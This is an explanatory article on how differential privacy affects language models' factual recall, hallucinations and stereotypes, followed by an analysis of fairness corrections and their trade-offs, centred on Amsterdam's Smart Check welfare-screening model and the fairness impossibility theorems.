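Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

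| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
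| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

VaultGemma scored lower than Gemma 3 on all six tests and beat GPT-2 on three. Its largest proportional loss was on TriviaQA. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA mostly asks about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents of a typical training collection, so VaultGemma's losses extend well beyond facts rare enough to be secrets.

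Some of the difference may come from training data or model size rather than privacy. Gemma 3 1B was trained on a different mixture of data from the private model, while Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture but has twice as many parameters. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that no exactly matched ordinary model exists.

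### False statements after private fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model normally and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on new data. This takes less computation, but it leaves the original training data unprotected. Ramesh and colleagues studied whether private fine-tuning makes models produce more false statements, known as hallucinations.

The researchers used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters whose original training data contain nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on 124 newer Wikipedia articles about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 other articles. The AI articles overlapped in subject, so a private model could learn facts from more than one record. The researchers then gave each model the title of an article and had it write the text. A second language model split the text into separate claims and checked each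 against the real article. The scores below are the average percentage of claims that the article supported. The last column covers 250 articles from GPT-J's original training data that were not used in fine-tuning.

| Model | New AI articles | New science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
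| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

Most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the AI articles disappeared when the fine-tuning was private. Earlier knowledge stayed largely intact, with no significant differences on older articles.

On the new articles, every gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning was significant when the researchers treated each generated text as a separate observation. But texts about the same topic are not fully independent, and when the researchers compared the models topic by topic, the gap on AI articles at ε = 16 was no longer significant. They also caution that the ε = 8 model may have scored below the original GPT-J on AI articles by chance.

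The size of the effect also depends on which language model checks the claims. With a different checker, the gap on science articles nearly vanished at two of the four settings for how randomly the models choose words. Because the private and ordinary models used different training settings, including batch sizes of 4,096 and 8, some of the gap may come from tuning, as it did with classifiers.

Human ratings also support the finding. Five computer science graduate students rated claims about 30 AI topics. Both models had high automatic scores on half of the topics and low scores on the other half. On the high-scoring topics, the raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true, against 43% for the private model with ε = 16. They judged 54% of the ordinary model's claims to be supported by the source article, against 32% of the private model's. On the low-scoring topics, the two models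 were about equally truthful, at 18% and 17%, but the share of supported claims was 19% for the ordinary model and 9% for the private one. The raters often disagreed with the automatic checker, so it may understate the harm, but 30 topics are too few to estimate by how much.

The private models filled their texts with false claims instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn, and the texts were only slightly shorter than the ordinary model's. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google coding system, the private models repeatedly described a video game. The ordinary model correctly said AlphaEvolve was an AI model but got its purpose wrong.

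Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, which scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored only 27.7% on the AI articles, most of which cover subjects that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. It scored 39.1% on the science articles, about the same as VaultGemma, although VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2's could not have.

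### How often a fact must recur

Noise seems to cause false statements by spreading probability over more of the possible next words. Ramesh and colleagues showed this with a simple model that counts which word follows which. Adding noise to the counts turns some zeros into positive numbers, so the model produces word pairs that never occurred in its data. The more noise they added, the more false statements it produced.

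The privately fine-tuned versions of GPT-J showed a similar flattening, with 90% of the probability spread over more candidate tokens than in the ordinary model. This happened on familiar text too, but there the likely candidates overlapped more with the ordinary model's (71%, against 62% on new text). This may be why private fine-tuning did less harm to older knowledge, though the evidence is only a correlation.

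To find out how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

- Without privacy, one appearance per pass was enough.
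- With an ε of 1,311, which is far too large to offer meaningful protection, the paper gives two different thresholds, 7 and 30 appearances per pass.
- With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.
- With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts.

A model that started from random parameters did worse. It needed 30 appearances per pass at an ε of 1,311 and learned nothing at stricter privacy budgets.

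These thresholds would not apply to a large training run. The experiment had only about 580 training examples per pass and used batches of 64, so the noise was large compared with the signal. VaultGemma learned some facts with an ε of 2 because it averaged over half a million sequences at a time. The experiment is more relevant to a hospital or law firm fine-tuning a model on a small set of records. Google suggests fine-tuning VaultGemma on sensitive healthcare and finance data in its model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, but warns that the model is not a knowledge base and may state falsehoods.

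Another option is to let a model look up rare facts instead of storing them. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a model was given relevant documents with a question, its accuracy depended less on how often the fact had appeared in the training data. But the document store then needs its own protection. Ramesh and colleagues cite Joo and colleagues (2026), who found that adding differential privacy to such a system's answers also increased false statements.

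### Stereotypes

Models learn stereotypes from repeated associations in text, so private training might weaken them too. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They first measured how often each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a similar sentence that contradicted the stereotype or left it out. A score of 50% is neutral.

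| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nine kinds of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar does not settle | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar settles | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma showed less stereotyping on every test except the last, where the models were about equal. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken learned associations between groups and traits. VaultGemma may instead have learned fewer associations of any kind, as its TriviaQA score suggests. It still had a basic command of language, since it chose a meaningful sentence over an unrelated one almost as often as the other models did.

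The improvement did not carry over consistently to the text the models wrote. The models completed prompts about men and women or Black and white people. In three of four comparisons, VaultGemma had the smallest gap in how favourably it portrayed the groups, but it never had the smallest gap in emotional tone. On one set of prompts, its average gap between men and women was 2.15 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for Gemma 3.

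Tests of classification and question answering revealed little, because the models could barely do the tasks. When predicting reoffending from COMPAS records, all three models made the same prediction for everyone. On multiple-choice questions with three options, VaultGemma was right about a third of the time, and its stereotype score was close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

All three were base models, which had not been further trained to act as assistants. VaultGemma was the only publicly available large language model pretrained using DP-SGD, and its results may not hold for larger private models or for private fine-tuning. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common because it reduced the influence of examples that went against the stereotype.

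## How correcting one bias can create another

Developers also correct bias directly by changing a model's training data, training procedure or final decisions. These corrections can shift errors onto people they were not meant to affect, or make groups more equal on one measure of fairness but less equal on another. Amsterdam ran into both problems between 2019 and 2023, when it tried to build a fair model for screening welfare applications.

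### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model could not reject anyone. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

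Most of the evidence on Smart Check's errors comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The investigative journalists behind this analysis designed tests for the city to run on its confidential data. The city gave them unusual access to the model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are still rare.

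The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in everyday work. The labels were also partly subjective. If staff had wrongly marked foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones, the model would have learned to repeat their mistakes.

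The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. It wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It decided against the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

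The city responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 50. The standard formula divides this expected number by the actual one:

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
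| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |

With these weights, each group counts as 50 cases of each kind, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western nationality as signs of a problem. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

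The correction left men's disadvantage in place and increased the bias against full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for non-parents, and that the gap grew after reweighting. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model's biases by nationality and sex were in the opposite direction from the first model's.

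| Who or what did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. The project team wanted another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, though it had measured their bias and not corrected it.

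### How the error rates are linked

Part of what happened follows from the formula given earlier for the false discovery rate (FDR), which depends on a group's base rate p, its false positive rate (FPR) and the share of its true cases that the model catches (TPR). Dividing wrong flags by correct ones gives

FDR / (1 − FDR) = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

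*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to show why measures of fairness conflict. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures on Amsterdam's first model to apply the formula. Dividing false positives as a share of all applications by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that did not merit investigation. The remaining share is the base rate.

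| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Share of true cases caught (calculated) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.444, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants. The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by this measure, because it flagged a far larger share of those whose applications were sound. But it looks biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because its flags on them were more often wrong.

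Now suppose the city had given the model a false positive rate of 30% for both groups and had it catch half of the true cases in each. The false discovery rate would be 29% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones, a gap of about 12 points instead of 6. This fits Lighthouse Reports' observation that, after reweighting, the gap in false positive rates shrank and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

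The city could instead have aimed for equal false positive rates of 30% and equal false discovery rates of one in three. The model would then have had to catch 68% of the true cases among Dutch applicants but only 40% among non-Dutch ones. The measure the city chose, false positive share, also creates a disparity. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant with a sound application. This is because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had sound applications, and only those applicants can be wrongly flagged.

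All these results depend on the recorded base rates, which are doubtful. These rates are close to the rate in the training data and far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers normally flagged, so they probably don't describe ordinary applicants. If biased labelling produced some of the difference between 60% and 47%, it also produced some of the conflict between the measures, and better labels would reduce that conflict.

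### What the impossibility theorems prove

The theorems about this conflict came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a US defendant's risk of re-arrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often. Other analysts objected to ProPublica's methods and pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of re-arrest.

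Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explained how both observations could be true. They considered scores between 0 and 1 and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be true cases.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.
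- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are true cases have the same average score in both groups.

ProPublica criticised COMPAS for failing the balance conditions, and its defenders argued that it was calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated and meet both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people who are not true cases, and y the average score of people who are. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so for each group

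(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which means x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

With base rates of 60% and 47%, x must equal both 1.5 × (1 − y) and 0.89 × (1 − y). This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Chouldechova's result describes the conflict in the bank's loan example and applies to any yes-or-no decision, including Smart Check's flags. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes that real data almost never have equal base rates or allow perfect prediction.

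Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that when base rates differ, statistical parity, in which both groups have the same average score, conflicts with calibration and also with the two balance conditions. For yes-or-no decisions, statistical parity means flagging equal shares of both groups. If base rates differ, a model with equal error rates across groups can do this only if it flags true cases no more often than anyone else, which makes it useless.

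These theorems hold however someone arrives at the scores, so they apply to human judges as much as to software. They rule out exact equality on certain sets of measures. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Lighthouse Reports goes further when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole and concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorems do not imply this, because a model can narrow several gaps and still be far from equality on all of them. Imagine a more accurate version of Smart Check that flags 38% of non-Dutch and 25% of Dutch applicants with sound applications, and catches 60% and 52% of the true cases. With the same base rates as before, every gap is smaller:

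| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | Imagined better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 13.4 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Share of true cases caught | 14.8 points | 8.0 points |

The imagined model also makes fewer errors of both kinds in both groups, so the first model would have no advantage over it. The theorems don't settle whether anyone could build the better model from Amsterdam's data, which is an empirical question.

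An Austrian study did narrow several gaps at once. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) examined a model that Austria's public employment service had designed to predict who would soon find work, so that staff could support the others. They also trained a similar model using records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. In the test data, the share of women who found work was 9 percentage points higher than the share of men, but the new model predicted a gap of 30 points. Women who needed help could therefore miss out on it.

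Reweighting reduced that 30-point gap to 10. It also cut the gap in false positive rates from 23 points to 9, and the gap in the share of successful job seekers correctly identified from 40 points to 10. Overall accuracy fell slightly. All three gaps narrowed, although no useful model could have eliminated all of them. The evidence is limited because the test set held only about 200 people and Achterhold and colleagues compared only men and women. They also did not report false discovery rates by sex, the measure that worsened in Amsterdam.

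### How close to equality a model can come

A city or a bank may accept error rates that differ by a few points between groups. Suppose Smart Check had wrongly flagged 22% of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications and 18% of Dutch ones, and had caught 68% of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants and 72% among Dutch applicants. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, the false discovery rates, or the shares of flagged applicants whose applications were sound, would be 18% and 22%. All three gaps would then be about four points. If the city had instead required Smart Check to flag 20% of sound applications and catch 70% of true cases in both groups, the false discovery rates would have differed by eight points.

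Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how often such compromises exist. In five real datasets, covering school results, loans, diabetes and US census surveys, they looked for ways to select a given number of people so that groups had nearly the same false positive, false negative and false discovery rates. They required 30% of each selection to be wrong, to imitate an imperfect model. They found a solution for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations of prediction task and protected attribute.

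When they allowed a difference of 5 points, they found solutions where base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. There were more solutions when base rates were near 50% and when the selection contained fewer errors. In one task about travel time in New York, base rates differed between racial groups by 21 points, yet there were solutions for selections of 5% to 55% of people. There were none for German exam results in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

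This is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which becomes strict only as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero and leaves more room when gaps are a few points wide. But the search program that Bell and colleagues used had access to everyone's true outcome and could pick any combination of people that balanced the rates, whereas a real model has to predict outcomes from incomplete information. The study shows that nearly equal selections exist, but not how to train a model to find one. The Smart Check example with four-point gaps has the same weakness, since it assumes a much more accurate model than Amsterdam built.

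*Fair Representation* (2021) proves that transforming the data before training to hide group membership can guarantee approximate fairness on many measures, but that the resulting models must lose some ability to tell true cases from others when base rates differ between groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) likewise finds that the more base rates differ, the more fairness a developer has to sacrifice to keep the same predictive information. It also proves that no finite checklist of fairness measures can certify a model as fair, so a model that passes several tests may still fail another.

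### Why Amsterdam's bias reversed

The theorems don't explain the reversal in the pilot, because the city used the same measure, the false positive share, before and after. Lighthouse Reports compared the reweighted model's results in the pilot with the first model's results on earlier applications, so both the model and the applicants had changed.

Reweighting can reverse a gap between groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in a simple model that uses group membership as an input, reweighting moves each group's predictions towards the overall base rate. In the example with 100 applicants from each group, a non-Western applicant's predicted risk would fall from 60% to 50%, and a Western applicant's would rise from 40% to 50%. When one group is larger, the overall rate is closer to that group's rate, so the smaller group's predictions move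 further.

They then simulated 3,000 datasets in which a minority made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. After reweighting, the model missed 37% of the minority's true cases, up from 31%, and this increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. With one type of model, a decision tree, reweighting turned a 0.3-point gap in missed cases into a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

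In Amsterdam, however, the reweighted model was nearly even between nationalities on the earlier applications. The change in the bias by sex is even harder to attribute to reweighting, because the city did not reweight by sex and the reweighted model still disadvantaged men on the earlier data. Something about the new applications, or about how staff judged them, probably mattered more. The pilot's pattern also matches the caseworkers' own bias against women and Dutch nationals. Running the first model on the pilot applications would directly test whether reweighting was responsible. If the same reversal appeared, reweighting would not be the cause.

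The threshold of 0.56 may have contributed to the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low for ordinary applicants, because the model had learned from data in which problems were far more common. It treats the reversal as a separate puzzle, but a low threshold can also change the balance between groups. If a model flags everyone, the false positive share equals the share of sound applications, which at the earlier base rates is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Flagging more people therefore tends to shift the measured burden towards the group with the lower base rate. This effect would be negligible if problems were rare. For example, with base rates of 6% and 8%, the shares would be 94% and 92%.

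The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of them. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes equally. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about one in thirty. The pilot gave the city good reason to doubt that the model was fair, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting bias against women.

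The case against reweighting is stronger for full-time parents, whose disadvantage grew when the city changed the weights. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so reweighting could only change how much features such as assets and earlier benefits counted. Anyone who resembled Western applicants on those features could then receive a higher score, which may be what happened to parents. The size of the effect is uncertain because the city could not exactly reproduce its original split of the data or its published results for the reweighted model.

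Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. Checking such groups requires a lot of data. Dividing 1,600 applications by sex, citizenship, parenthood and two age bands gives 16 groups, with an average of 100 applications each. If the model wrongly flags 10% of applications, each group has only about ten wrong flags, which is enough to reveal only the largest differences between groups.

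## What bias correction costs in accuracy

Even a correction that narrows one gap without widening another can make a model less accurate. For a fixed set of data and labels, a fairness requirement cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy. In a real project the loss may be small, because few models come close to that maximum. Biased labels can also make a gain in accuracy look like a loss.

### The price of a constraint

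A fairness constraint is a rule that a model must satisfy, such as approving equal shares of two groups. The rule excludes some models, so the developer has to settle for a less accurate one unless the most accurate model already satisfies it. This argument is about the best possible model. A constraint may still make a real model more accurate on new data by reducing overfitting. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) credits this possibility to earlier work.

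Suppose a bank has six loan applicants in two groups and knows each one's chance of repaying:

| Group A | Chance of repaying | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80% | B1 | 60% |
| A2 | 60% | B2 | 40% |
| A3 | 40% | B3 | 30% |

A decision is correct if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. To be right as often as possible, the bank approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, which means A1, A2 and B1. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 for group A and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 for group B, for a total of 3.9 out of 6, or 65%.

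Before any correction, the bank approves two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B. It can equalise the rates by also approving B2. Approving B2 has a 40% chance of being right, compared with 60% for refusing, so expected accuracy falls to 3.7 correct decisions out of 6, or 61.7%. Refusing A2 instead would also equalise the rates and lower expected accuracy to 61.7%.

Many developers use a penalty instead of a strict rule. The program then minimises

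error rate + λ × gap between the groups

The multiplier λ is the number of points of accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap by one point. In the example, closing a gap of 33.3 points lowers accuracy by 3.33 points, or 0.1 for each point of the gap. The program therefore closes the gap if λ is above 0.1 and leaves it unchanged if λ is below 0.1.

The same price can take the form of a separate threshold for each group. For equal approval rates, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the best thresholds as

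½ ± λ / (2π)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. The sign is plus for the group with the higher approval rate and minus for the other. With λ at 0.1 and groups of equal size, the thresholds are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, exactly the chances of A2 and B2. The threshold moves further for a smaller group, because each decision changes that group's approval rate by more. If group B made up a tenth of applicants and λ were 0.05, its threshold would fall to 25%, while group A's would rise only to about 53%.

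With separate thresholds, two people who are equally likely to repay can get different answers. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and Feller, 2017) examines this conflict in pretrial detention decisions. It shows that a single risk threshold maximises public safety and holds everyone to the same standard, whereas several common fairness constraints require different thresholds by race.

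A better algorithm cannot remove the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every decision rule on the Pareto frontier applies a threshold to each group. No rule that uses the same information about the same population can improve on that frontier, whether the developer corrects the data, the training or the final decisions. In one of their examples, even a model without access to the protected attribute had group-specific thresholds.

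Accuracy falls faster as the gap between groups narrows. Reversing the decision on an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.02, compared with 0.2 for an applicant at 60% and 0.8 for one at 90%. A program therefore changes the closest cases first. Tests in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) fit this pattern. On four standard datasets, covering income, re-arrest, medical spending and credit, accuracy was fairly stable under small and moderate fairness penalties and fell visibly under large ones. The results for credit were erratic because that dataset has only 1,000 records.

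### Levelling down

The bank can equalise approval rates by approving B2 or by refusing A2, and the two options are equally accurate. But approving B2 gives someone a loan, while refusing A2 takes a loan away and helps no other applicant. Refusing A2 is an example of levelling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

The bank's calculation does not rule out refusing A2, and a small change in the numbers would favour it. If A2 had a 58% chance of repaying, refusing A2 would give an accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 61.3% for approving B2. A program that maximised accuracy under the constraint would then refuse A2.

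Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is a general problem. A rule that two rates must be equal does not specify how high they should be, so the program equalizes them at whichever level reduces accuracy least. Accuracy falls least when the program changes the model's lowest-confidence decisions, and both groups have some of these. The program therefore usually raises the rate for one group and lowers it for the other.

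In one hypothetical example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can have it label more Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the hospital will not accept any more false alarms, it can still close the remaining gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This last step makes the detection rates equal, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

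Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell tested whether standard software behaves this way by running the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult census data. They used a more complex model so that it could treat the groups differently. They tried three constraints: equal rates of positive decisions, equal shares of positive cases correctly identified, and equal shares of negative cases correctly identified. Each time, the constrained rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit produced the same pattern with reweighting. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of positive cases correctly identified for every group.

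The better-off group's loss may be necessary for the other group's gain, so the loss alone does not prove levelling down. To test whether it was necessary, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the equality rule with a minimum rate of positive decisions that every group had to reach. On the Adult data, they could raise women's rate as far as the standard method had without lowering men's rate or accuracy, so men's loss under the standard method had not been necessary for women's gain. Overall accuracy was also higher than under the standard method. Raising women's rate to men's original rate reduced accuracy more than the standard method did.

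The bank could likewise require an approval rate of at least two-thirds in each group, which it would meet by approving B2. This assumes the bank can fund a fourth loan and that a loan benefits someone with a 60% chance of defaulting. If the number of loans is fixed, helping group B would mean refusing someone in group A. That would be redistribution rather than levelling down, since someone in group B would gain.

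Levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, which Mittelstadt and colleagues regard as a legitimate temporary protest against inequality. They think developers seldom have such a reason and often do not notice that they are levelling down, because fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups. Reporting each group's rate before and after the correction would show when this happens.

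Wilms and Heitz found that when a fairness measure counts how much a decision benefits or harms each person, the rule on the frontier may select the members of a group who are least likely to succeed and reject those most likely to. A developer who looked only at each group's averages would miss this.

### Small losses in public services

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much correcting bias reduced accuracy in four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places.

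| Programme | What the model predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Who would be jailed again within a year | White, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing inspections, San José | Which buildings had serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for school students, El Salvador | Who would drop out | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
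| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | Which projects would miss their funding goal | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three used data from government partners, and the fourth simulated a programme with public data. Accuracy meant precision, the share of selected cases that were true cases. Fairness meant equal recall, so that people who needed help were equally likely to get it in each group.

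The researchers gave each group its own threshold and kept the total number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds using one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do. Without this correction, recall was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas programme, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The correction greatly reduced the disparities in all four programmes. Precision never changed by more than one percentage point, which is five people on the Kansas list of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

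These results are consistent with the bank example, in which each group had only three members and even the least damaging change reduced accuracy substantially. In a large population, many people have scores close to the cut-off. Swapping someone with a 52% chance of being a true case for someone with a 50% chance lowers the expected number of true cases selected by only 0.02.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that having few places also helped keep the loss in accuracy small. When a programme can reach only the people with the highest scores, many true cases fall just below the cut-off as well as just above it, so small threshold changes are enough to equalise recall. They expect larger losses where a programme has more places or where the model predicts much worse for one group, but they did not test either explanation. The correction was also less reliable for Hispanic people, who made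 up about 11% of the Kansas population studied.

### When the labels are biased

All these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Suppose B2's true chance of repaying is 60%, and the bank's records suggest 40% only because staff recorded some repayments by similar customers as defaults.

| The bank's choice | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A1, A2 and B1 | 65.0% | 61.7% |
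| Also approve B2 | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Approve only A1 and B1 | 61.7% | 58.3% |

Approving B2 appears to lower accuracy by 3.3 points but actually raises it by 3.3. Levelling down appears to lower accuracy by the same amount, and it does make the decisions worse.

Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea on the COMPAS re-arrest records. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, sampled people so that both groups had the same re-arrest rate, and then added biased errors to the labels. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the original ones.

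This result depends on the groups really being equal, because the models had to give both groups equal rates of positive predictions. When Wick and colleagues kept the recorded difference in re-arrest rates, fairness reduced accuracy at first and increased it only after they added enough bias to the labels.

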